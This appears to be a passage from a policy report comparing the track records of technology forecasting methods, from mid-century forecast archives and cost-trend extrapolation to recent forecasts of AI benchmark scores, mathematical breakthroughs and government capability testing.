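Only two of the nine features, method and horizon, made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, gave the most accurate dates. Experts' forecasts were the most likely to come true eventually, so Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect developments too early as too late.

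The study grew out of a project for the US Defense Department that had checked 310 forecasts. New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) describes a 2012 expansion in which analysts extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them. Numerical trends again did best, and six of the eight methods beat a random guess.

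In a follow-up by the same company, experts did worst at predicting both whether and when events would happen, so its results don't support relying on experts for the first and data for the second. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, examined 16 documents from 1964 to 2000 with forecasts at least ten years ahead, covering population, the economy and the environment as well as technology. Mullins could check 435 forecasts, and left 12 with very large errors out of the statistical analysis. The table shows the five main methods, with percentages calculated from Mullins's counts.

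| Method | Forecasts | Came true at some point (%) | Came true within the allowed window (%) | Average error of those that came true (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 67 | 49 | 5.4 |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 69 | 42 | 7.3 |
| Models | 107 | 59 | 38 | 5.0 |
| Scenarios and games | 128 | 50 | 31 | 6.7 |
| Expert judgment | 58 | 33 | 17 | 10.1 |

The bottom row mostly reflects one study, because nearly all the expert forecasts came from Gordon and Helmer's 1964 RAND study. The qualitative trends came from one NASA report. Three documents supplied nearly all the quantitative trends, and their success rates were 68 percent (NASA on space), 43 percent (the United Nations on urban and rural population) and 20 percent (the UN's food agency on farming). These rates differ more than those of the best and worst methods in the table, even though the three documents used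 the same method. The tasks differed too, since a demographer projecting the size of cities has decades of census figures and a RAND panelist predicting when heredity would be controlled chemically had no comparable data.

Some of the RAND items were also hard to score. One predicted that by 1984 soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon, although the bazooka had appeared in 1942. In such cases, Mullins's reviewers assumed they were probably misreading the forecast.

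Mullins concludes that every method beat an uninformed guess, which would have succeeded an estimated 21 percent of the time. But expert judgment succeeded less often than that, and the statistical test showed only that it was not significantly worse than guessing. The Open Philanthropy Project, the grant-making organisation that commissioned the study, says in *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* that the guessing baselines in both this study and the 2013 one are unconvincing.

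The two studies also differ in their results by forecast horizon. Mullins found success rates of 34 percent at ten years, 33 percent at 11 to 20 years and 37 percent beyond 20 years. For technology alone, 37 percent of the long-range forecasts succeeded, compared with 14 percent in the earlier study. Both studies used the same timing rule, so the choice of documents probably explains most of the difference. Open Philanthropy had picked its documents partly for their analytical rigour.

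### Forecasts that had only to meet a deadline

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reports that a panel judged about 80 percent of the computing and communication forecasts correct, but fewer than half of those in each other field.

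In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) explains that eight judges independently rated each of the 100 forecasts on a five-point scale. The top rating was for remarkable predictions that had come true, and the bottom rating was for those that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "good", and about 45 did. The best-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business and television broadcast directly from satellites to homes. Human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

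Albright argues that the computing forecasts succeeded because capabilities were already rising and costs falling steadily in 1967. If so, the 80 percent figure is evidence that forecasters can follow a fast but steady trend, but little evidence that they can foresee a break in one.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They said that responsible people considered each innovation very likely, and that they themselves would accept 90 to 95 percent of those judgments. Muehlhauser considers other readings of this remark but thinks it most likely means they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive by 2000, about twice as many as did.

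Military forecasts did even better than those on Albright's list. Kott and Perconti took 81 statements about the technology of land warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. They dropped vague statements and removed caveats, so that "X may be possible if research succeeds" became "X will be available". Ten senior US Army scientists then scored the statements in their own fields on a scale from 0 to 1, giving partial credit. A statement scored 1 if, by 2020, anyone in a technologically developed country had qualified a working system in tests, offered it for sale or put it into use, even experimentally.

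The average score was 0.76. Technologies for handling information, such as sensors, cyber warfare and command systems, averaged 0.87, and weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. Weapons aimed at targets in direct view did worst, at 0.50.

Some of these successes required little foresight. A 1997 source predicted that an infantry soldier would be able to carry a miniature precision weapon that could destroy a tank. The US Army had begun issuing the Javelin, a shoulder-fired guided anti-tank missile, the year before, although the forecaster may have had something smaller in mind. Other forecasts contradicted each other. One source predicted electromagnetic guns on aircraft, while another ruled them out on any air or ground platform. An official who read both in 2000 would have had to choose between them, and the average score does not show how well that choice would have turned out.

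Kott and Perconti did not look for technologies that all five works had missed. They call this a profound limitation and say that failing to forecast a technology is as serious as forecasting one that never appears.

### Why the rates cannot be ranked

Suppose a 1995 forecast predicted a scouting robot for 2020, and a company put one on sale in 2005. Kott and Perconti's rule would count the forecast as a success because the robot existed by the deadline. Fye and colleagues' rule would count it as a failure because the robot came 15 years early, more than the seven and a half years of error allowed for this forecast. A military planner who had relied on the date would also consider the forecast a failure.

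Mullins found that about 56 percent of the forecasts came true at some point, but only 36 percent did so within the required time window. The timing requirement therefore lowered the success rate of the same forecasts by about 20 percentage points. Giving partial credit and excluding vague statements both raise scores.

Open Philanthropy adds that most old forecasts lack a stated level of confidence and a simple baseline, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time. Without a baseline, nobody can tell whether a 76 percent success rate reflects skill or easy predictions.

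Comparisons within one study are safer than comparisons across studies, since every forecast is at least scored by the same rule. Forecasts about computing or information technology scored highest in three of these archives, although different people scored each archive under different rules. The evidence that quantitative methods outperform expert judgment comes mainly from one company's work, but research on technology costs supports it.

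### What trend extrapolation can and cannot do

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested trend extrapolation on the costs of 53 technologies. They put themselves in the position of someone in the past, forecast later costs from the data available by then, and compared the forecasts with what happened. Their model has two parts:

log of this year's cost = log of last year's cost + average yearly change + random shock

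The forecast starts from the latest cost and continues the average past change. Each shock has a lasting effect, so shocks accumulate and forecasts further ahead are less certain. If the average change were known exactly, quadrupling the horizon would double the typical error in the logarithm of the cost. But forecasters must estimate the average from a short history, which adds to the error.

Solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and their price had fallen about 10 percent a year since 1980. At that rate, they would cost 26 cents in 2024 and 14 cents in 2030. Farmer and Lafond used the forecast errors from all the technologies they studied to put a range around such forecasts, and estimated a 5 percent chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. By 2024, modules were selling for roughly 10 cents, already below the forecast for 2030.

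Experts have often done worse. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that Meng and colleagues (2021) found experience curves, which relate a technology's cost to how much of it has been produced, predicted energy costs more accurately than experts did. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three for decades. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar panels and batteries remained too pessimistic. For both nuclear and solar power, the past record was a better guide than the forecasts.

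But trend extrapolation cannot predict a break, because it uses only past data and sets the expected value of the next shock to zero. Farmer and Lafond's data contained several clear breaks, which they did not model. The breaks therefore appear only as larger forecast errors, which widen the forecast range for every technology without indicating which trend will break or when. They argue that breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting useless. That is a fair conclusion about average accuracy, but it offers little reassurance to a government worried about one particular break.

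The method also needs historical data. *The structure of technological learning*, a study of machines that make hydrogen from water, found that early in a technology's life, several defensible models gave very different future costs, even with the same assumed learning rate. The geothermal paper describes a partial solution from Sievert and colleagues (2024), who asked experts how complex a design was and how much it had to be customised, then derived a likely rate of cost reduction from the answers. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected ranges overlapped 83 to 100 percent with actual costs. This approach makes better use of experts, but they still need a design to assess.

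### How often trends have jumped

The research group AI Impacts has tried to measure how often technological trends jump. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) expresses the size of each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a measure has been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 five years ago. If a new development takes it to 800, the gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Subtracting the five years that have passed gives a jump of 95 years.

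The researchers examined 38 trends and found 88 jumps equal to at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate. Of these, 39 were large, meaning they equaled at least 100 years of progress. Many of the jumps occurred in trends so noisy or sparse that almost any new point might have looked surprising. Only ten events produced a large jump that stood out clearly from the earlier trend.

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes ten discontinuities: the Pyramid of Djoser, the oversized steamship Great Eastern, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a German long-range gun from the First World War, nuclear weapons, the intercontinental missile, and a ceramic superconductor.

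The size of a jump depends on what is measured. Nuclear weapons advanced explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of about 7,000 years of progress, but did not clearly make explosions cheaper. *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* notes that two famous breakthroughs, penicillin and the Haber process, which made artificial fertiliser possible, were not discontinuities by AI Impacts' definition. AI Impacts also found no jump of ten years when a neural network won the 2012 image-recognition contest, although it had only two years of earlier results for comparison.

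Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, contained at least one large, clear jump. This share is a poor guide to technology in general because the researchers looked for trends that were likely to have jumped. They collected around ninety suggestions, many from an online appeal (AI Impacts, 2019). Suppose there were 1,000 comparable trends, only 12 contained a large jump, and people suggested all 12 because they made good stories. The researchers would still have found 12 trends with large jumps, but the true share would be 1.2 percent. AI Impacts therefore treats its figure as a loose upper bound. Short histories could instead make the figure too low, since a trend followed for only a few decades may have jumped before the data begin.

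On average, each trend had about one large, clear jump per 1,000 years. At that rate, a ministry that followed 100 trends would see one jump every ten years, and probably fewer if it had not chosen trends for their dramatic changes. The average includes long periods when technology changed slowly, so it may be too low for the present.

Grace found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. These findings are more useful for warning than the overall rate of jumps, though Grace stresses that this was a quick check. If the pattern holds, a government that has just seen a jump should expect further fast progress, even though it failed to anticipate the jump itself.

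Some jumps were foreseeable. A ballistic missile cannot cross the Atlantic unless it flies far faster than any aircraft of the 1950s. Rockets were improving faster than aircraft, but they did not count in the record for crossing the ocean until they had the range to cross it. When they did, in 1957, the record jumped by about 500 years of progress. A forecaster could have predicted this jump by tracking the range of rockets, but not by extrapolating crossing times alone.

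### Standing systems and signals from research papers

A one-off forecast cannot account for changes that happen after it is published. The US National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) considers how to keep forecasts up to date. The Defense Department's research directorate and the Defense Intelligence Agency requested the work after adversaries surprised American forces with technologies not usually thought of as weapons.

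The committee compared three existing systems with an ideal one. It included X2, which the sponsor had commissioned in 2007, at the sponsor's request. National Academies reports, however, that X2 had not yet produced enough data for a meaningful analysis of disruptive technologies. Another of the systems, TechCast, asked experts when technologies would reach 30 percent adoption. Kott and Perconti cite TechCast's own finding of an average variance of three years in one direction and one year in the other at ten-year horizons. Expert opinion apparently determined when adoption had reached 30 percent.

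A second report followed a workshop in San Francisco in November 2009. New Space Economy's *Forecasting Disruptive Technologies and Anticipating Disruptive Innovation* (2026) outlines the design of the system, which would gather ideas from many kinds of people and build them into narratives about possible futures. Analysts would work backwards from each narrative to a roadmap, then watch for signals that a step on it had happened. For intercontinental missiles, one signal would have been a rocket test at a certain range.

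Like the scenario-based scanning that Rowe and colleagues propose, this design depends on someone having imagined the outcome. It was a proposal, so it has no success rate to compare with those of other methods. The committee also held that accuracy was desirable but not necessarily required for a successful forecast, partly because nobody can know it in advance. Officials do have to act without knowing it, but a permanent system should check its forecasts afterwards, which it can do more easily than a committee that disbands.

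Another approach is to search research papers and patents for fields that are starting to grow. New Space Economy describes a 2024 version by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. Its researchers sorted more than 259 million publications into clusters of related work, looked for trends, and then held structured discussions with experts about what the results meant. This approach could have given useful notice of gene editing, because papers on the subject multiplied after 2012, years before the first gene-edited babies were born.

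Tracking clusters of related papers cannot predict a discovery, because a cluster grows only after other scientists have read a result and built on it. Patent data lag even further, since patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. A cluster can also grow rapidly around a mistaken result. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, and hundreds of papers followed before most physicists concluded that the claim was wrong.

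No government appears to have published a test of software for detecting emerging research that shows what share of important fields it flagged, how early, and with how many false alarms. *WISDOM* (2024), which proposes an AI-based detection method, points to the lack of complete and accurate historical data on emerging technologies as one obstacle. A fair test would run the software on papers published up to a past year, such as 2010, and compare the fields it flagged with an independent list of those that later became important.

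### What each method can detect

| Method | Suited to | Blind to |
|---|---|---|
| Expert judgment | Developments that specialists already think feasible | Results that contradict accepted theory; exact dates |
| Trend extrapolation | The pace of steady change in a measured quantity | Breaks in the trend; technologies with no history |
| Tracking a faster-growing rival | The date when a known technology will overtake another | Rivals that nobody is measuring |
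| Narratives with signals to watch | Progress towards an outcome someone has imagined | Outcomes nobody has imagined |
| Clusters of papers and patents | Fields that grow after a discovery | The discovery; secret or unpublished work |

Almost all of these methods would have missed the ceramic superconductors. The record temperature for superconductivity had been rising by about 0.4 degrees a year, and scientists understood the accepted theory to rule out superconductivity above about −243°C. The 1986 discovery raised the record by as much as 26 years of earlier progress, and the material that followed in 1987 raised it by as much as 140. Trend extrapolation would have predicted neither, and there was no fast-growing cluster of papers on ceramics to find. The known warning, in the comments on Japan's Delphi survey, never reached the published forecast.

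## How forecasts of AI capability have scored

In recent years forecasters have answered many narrow questions about AI, such as what score the best model would reach on a named test by a given date, and enough of those dates have passed to score the answers. Forecasters usually underestimated how fast AI's test scores would rise. In November 2026 a mathematician working with AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics, years or decades earlier than forecasters had expected. Well-known predictions about AI in the workplace have more often set dates that were too early.

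### Scores on named tests

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 80 experts on global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Four of the AI questions were about how well AI would do on named tests, and the table shows the probability, in percent, that each group gave to the actual result.

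| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3 | 21.4 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2 | 25 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1 | 43.5 |
| Gold at the mathematics olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3 | 8.6 |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, but they still thought each was less likely than not. The four errors were not independent, because every outcome depended on how quickly language models improved. Anyone who misjudged that would probably have been wrong on all four.

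But other groups made the same mistake. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) scored the 69 that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) and overestimated the growth of computing power and of the number of research papers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked biosecurity experts when AI would match a team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Most said 2030 or later, but a model did so in early 2025.

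Forecasts for a single year have done better. The research group Epoch AI scored a survey that asked participants how the best models would do on five benchmarks in 2025.

| Benchmark | Score when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
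| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. The group expected FrontierMath scores to rise twentyfold. But OpenAI announced its o3 model around the time of the survey, and o3 raised the best FrontierMath score from 2 to 24 percent, so forecasting that benchmark was much easier for participants who answered after the announcement.

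### Forecasts that came too early

Prominent people in AI have often erred in the other direction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven well-publicised predictions and had settled five by September 2026. It lists one as correct, that AI would win gold at the mathematics olympiad, and four as having missed their dates. Geoffrey Hinton had predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Dario Amodei that it would write 90 percent of code by 2025, Elon Musk that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

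A success rate of one in five is weak evidence about forecasters in general, because the ledger's editors look for the most attention-grabbing claims. Three of the four speakers also ran AI companies and gained from high expectations. Still, the correct forecast concerned a contest with fixed rules, while at least three of the failures were about jobs. A hospital that wants to replace radiologists needs approval from regulators and the trust of its doctors as well as an accurate model. Korean experts had similarly underestimated social obstacles in 1994.

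Experts in the 2022 tournament were also much too optimistic about some technologies other than AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount. Their low forecasts for AI therefore didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate technology, and a ministry could not have corrected all their forecasts by assuming that every technology would arrive sooner.

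### Gold at the mathematics olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try to solve six hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records two AI risk researchers' forecasts of whether an AI would win gold by 2025. Christiano gave this an 8 percent chance, and Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 percent. Christiano also gave a 4 percent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem.

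In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model scored 35 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for gold, according to the announcement reproduced by the programmer Willison. A Google DeepMind model got the same score. Christiano conceded, but Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely and would have told a government so. Under the rule the two had discussed, Yudkowsky earned one "bit" of credit because he had given gold twice the probability that Christiano had. An observer who had trusted them equally should then trust Yudkowsky twice as much on such questions, or less, because neither had studied the subject closely.

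Neither model solved the sixth and hardest problem in 2025, so Christiano's other forecast held up. A year later, several AI systems scored full marks.

Forecasters did better closer to the event but remained hesitant. Traders on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* put the chance at 45 percent some time after September 2024, although an AI had already reached silver level that July. In *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad*, qumeric (2022) asked Metaculus users about the equivalent programming contest. They forecast November 2025, but the result came in February 2025, about ten months early.

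Forecasters could predict to within a year or so when AI would succeed in these contests because the intermediate steps were visible. For example, an AI that wins silver is probably close to winning gold. The great open problems had no such intermediate steps.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how closely the prime numbers follow their average spacing. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step of an argument.

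*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies the proof as correct. Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof.

Forecasters had expected this much later:

| Date of forecast | Who | Expected year of a proof |
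|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 21 Metaculus users | 2059 |
| July 2026 | Metaculus | 2040s |
| October 2026 | The mathematician Terence Tao | 2050 |
| Mid-November 2026 | Metaculus | 2035 |

The first figure appears among the forecasts related to the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports Tao's suggestion and the last Metaculus estimate. The July figure comes from *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), which points out that many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts up to date. In November they probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, but still well after 2026.

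The dates in these forecasts were useless, but the revisions to them were informative. The Metaculus estimate moved about 24 years earlier in one year, although the first and last figures may come from differently worded questions. By contrast, Japan's forecast dates for preventing the spread of cancer moved later by about a year for every year that passed. An official who tracked the revisions to the AI forecasts and ignored the dates themselves would have had reason for concern by the summer of 2026.

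Questions about any Millennium problem gave better notice than questions about this one. In late 2025, 61 Metaculus users expected the next solution in September 2031, and users answering isinlor's question gave AI a 38 percent chance of producing it. A separate group of 182 users put the probability at 58 percent on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that in September 2026 OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The larger group had leaned the right way, and the smaller group's date was five years too late. An official visiting the site beforehand would have had no obvious way to tell which forecast to believe.

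A very low forecast can be correct and still mislead if it covers only a short period. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, by clearthis and Caracoa, had a deadline of July 2025, and users gave a probability of 1 percent. No AI system solved one by then, but the first solution came little more than a year later.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its standing panel of AI experts, economists and policy specialists how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered in August and September 2025. The median forecast was 60 percent, according to Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, with a quarter of the experts above 81 percent and another quarter below 30 percent. The median for 2030 was 20 percent, according to a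 news summary by Bazir.

A reviewer using Japan's method would count "by 2040" as a success because the event happened before the deadline. But a ministry that relied on the panel would have thought there was a one in five chance of such a result before 2030, and the first one came about a year after the experts answered.

What counts also depends on a question's exact wording, so the same event can come decades early on one question and leave another open. Twenty Metaculus users gave a median of June 2035 for an AI "operating independently" to solve a Millennium problem and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The Riemann proof does not meet that condition. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, and he released code with no journal article.

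Forecasters may have overcorrected afterwards. Mowshowitz reports that the probability on a betting market that someone would settle P versus NP, another Millennium problem, before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50 percent within about a week. He considers the old probability too low and the new one an overreaction.

### Expert judgment against measured trends

In surveys, AI researchers have also changed their forecasts after a breakthrough rather than before it. Grace, who catalogued historical discontinuities for AI Impacts, led several of these surveys. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), the median researcher expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, which ChatGPT could arguably do in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a 50 percent chance that machines would outperform people at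 every task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had given 2060. Researchers brought the date forward by 13 years only after ChatGPT's public release, which came between the two surveys.

Extending a trend has worked well where someone had a good measure. In their 1995 AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. It reached the rating of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, the year IBM's Deep Blue beat him. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) contrasts this with most earlier AI forecasts, which had fared badly, and suggests that they failed because they concerned machine intelligence in general, for which nobody had a scale.

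In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that nothing would change and one that the current trend would continue. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than a typical member's, but it did not beat the trend rule either. The rules scored well partly because the 38 questions covered topics such as nuclear weapons, bioweapons and energy, where many things change slowly, so the results are weaker evidence against expert judgment than they seem. The no-change rule would have done very badly on AI benchmarks.

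METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides a better comparison. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of the software tasks, in hours of a human expert's work, that the model completes at a given success rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports its panel's forecasts of this measure, made between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the best model had a horizon of 1.5 hours at 80 percent success. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5.

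The experts predicted that the 80 percent horizon would grow from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months, which means doubling about every seven months. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, measured at 50 percent success. If the 80 percent horizon kept that pace, it would reach nearly eight hours by the end of 2026. The experts were in effect predicting that progress would slow to about half its recent speed.

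On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. Most of the rise that the experts expected by December had already happened. The experts expected models to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected 2028. Starting from the May result, models would reach eight hours by about February 2027 if the figure doubled every seven months, and in the autumn of 2026 if it doubled every 3.5 months.

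Trends can also mislead, especially when a forecaster has only a few months of data. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Redwood Research, 2025) lowered the odds of AI fully automating its own research before 2028 because progress that year had not been unusually fast. It argued that most ways of getting there so soon would need a breakthrough that departed from the trend. In 2026 the same blog raised its expectations after several models in a row had exceeded them. Both changes were reasonable given the latest evidence, but a government that rewrote its plans each time would have reversed itself within months.

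### Breaks in a trend, or steady progress unnoticed

A model's score can jump suddenly without a sudden change in its ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed tasks on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones abruptly succeeded. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness often came from how researchers scored the answers.

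Suppose a problem has ten steps, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If the steps are independent and equally hard, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy on each step | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 99% | 90% |

The model improves a great deal between the first row and the third, but it still nearly always fails if only complete answers count. It improves by about as much again between the third row and the last, and by that measure it seems to have learned the subject suddenly.

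This explains some jumps, but probably not all. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained small models repeatedly from different random starting points. Some runs improved smoothly with size and others jumped. They argue that the probability of a successful run can change gradually even though any single run either learns the skill or does not. A company that trains one very large model sees only one run, so the change could look abrupt on any metric, both to its staff and to a government watching it.

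For policy, what often matters is whether the complete answer is correct. Software with one wrong step in ten may not run at all, so the jump from 11 to 90 percent of complete answers correct matters to anyone who wants to use or misuse the model. The dispute over metrics matters mainly for early warning, because if accuracy on single steps was rising all along, someone could have measured it and predicted the jump.

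The mathematical results of 2026 also followed a long series of advances. AI reached silver level at the olympiad in 2024, gold in 2025 and full marks in 2026. Howlett reported on 12 August 2026, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude could not prove the Riemann hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution followed in September, and on 6 October the company released hundreds of mathematical results at once. Alpöge's timeline of the advances behind his proof begins with one of those results and ends on 16 November, less than six weeks later.

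Anyone following these events could have expected AI to solve some major open problem soon, but they could not have predicted when it would solve the Riemann hypothesis, because nobody knew how hard that problem was. In chess, forecasters could compare computers' ratings with Kasparov's, but the Riemann hypothesis had no such measure of difficulty. Häggström mentions the suggestion that it may have been easier than mathematicians thought, which would mean that forecasters misjudged the problem's difficulty as well as AI's ability. He doesn't find this reassuring, since better methods for building AI could also be easier to find than people think.

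Solving a problem named in advance is better evidence of AI capability than a success selected afterwards. When a company announces solutions to hundreds of problems, outsiders may suspect that AI solved only the ones that happened to suit it. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's argument that this explanation fails for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it beforehand as a sign of dangerously advanced AI.

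AI Impacts measures discontinuities in years of progress at the earlier rate, which does not suit a trend this fast. If the time horizon doubles every 3.5 months, a ten-year jump would suddenly make it about 20 billion times longer. The May result doubled the horizon, so it counts as a jump of 3.5 months. AI may never have a discontinuity by this measure, even though its progress could leave a government unprepared every year.

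### What carries over to national foresight

The AI forecasts are easier to score than most Delphi items because they specify a measure, a threshold and a date. A reviewer has to decide what counts as unnatural in Japan's 2019 item on conversing "without seeming unnatural", but anyone can look up whether a model scored 35 points. National survey organisers could write some of their items this way and ask for a probability by each of several years as well as a median date. The expert panel's 20 percent for 2030 was far more useful to an official than its 60 percent for 2040.

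The results also support combining many people's answers, as Delphi surveys do. But here too, an official who saw only the combined figure of 60 percent would have missed a large disagreement among the experts, a quarter of whom were almost sure.

Precise wording works less well in long-range forecasts, because tests become obsolete. Researchers released the MATH benchmark in 2021, and within a few years the best models had nearly mastered it. A panel writing items in 1992 for 2020 could not have named MATH or any other benchmark now in use, so it had to describe abilities in ordinary words. Some measures last, such as chess ratings and perhaps the length of tasks a computer can complete, but nobody in 1992 was measuring task length.

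It is also unclear whether people who forecast well over three years forecast well over thirty. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on the questions already settled was almost uncorrelated with participants' estimates of the risks by 2100. On this evidence, a ministry cannot use short-range scores to pick out the best long-range forecasters.

Finally, these contests do not measure sensitivity, because the organisers chose every question. The forecasters underestimated AI's performance on the tests they were given, but the contests did not examine whether they would have thought of the right tests themselves, which is the part of the problem that national programs have found hardest.

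## Monitoring AI for capability jumps

By late 2026 several governments and research groups were testing AI models as companies released them, and sometimes earlier. Officials can use these tests to detect a capability jump after it happens, often within weeks, even if nobody predicted it. Such prompt measurement is valuable because forecasters had underestimated most of the rises in test scores they were asked to predict.

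### What Britain's testers measure

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested leading models since November 2023. Its staff give models tasks in cyber security, chemistry, biology and software, and compare the results with those of human experts. They also test how easily people can get round a model's safeguards. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, first published in December 2025, draws on tests of more than 30 models. The best models' success rate on software tasks that would take a person at least an hour rose from less than 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent by mid-2025.

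The institute also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models complete half the time, measured by how long an expert would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it cut the estimate to 4.7 months. Two models that it tested that spring, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did substantially better than either trend implied, according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

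Starting from one-hour tasks, the revision more than doubled the task length models were projected to manage a year later, from 2.8 hours under the November estimate to 5.9 hours under the February estimate. A program that reported once a year could have left officials relying on the older figure for months, and a survey run every five years would have missed the change.

The AI Security Institute's tasks are well defined, so it also avoids verdicts as loose as "partly realized". But it withholds the details of its riskiest tasks, so outsiders have to trust its grading. The results also depend on how much computing power testers let a model use. The institute found that raising this limit changed both the measured capability and the apparent speed of progress, so testers who changed the limit could mistake the effect for a jump in capability.

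The institute is less able to detect abilities it has not thought to test, because it concentrates on risks that already worry the government. It also leaves forecasting to others and warns readers not to treat its trends report as a forecast. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes the institute's admission that the cyber results do not establish when AI will reach particular thresholds.

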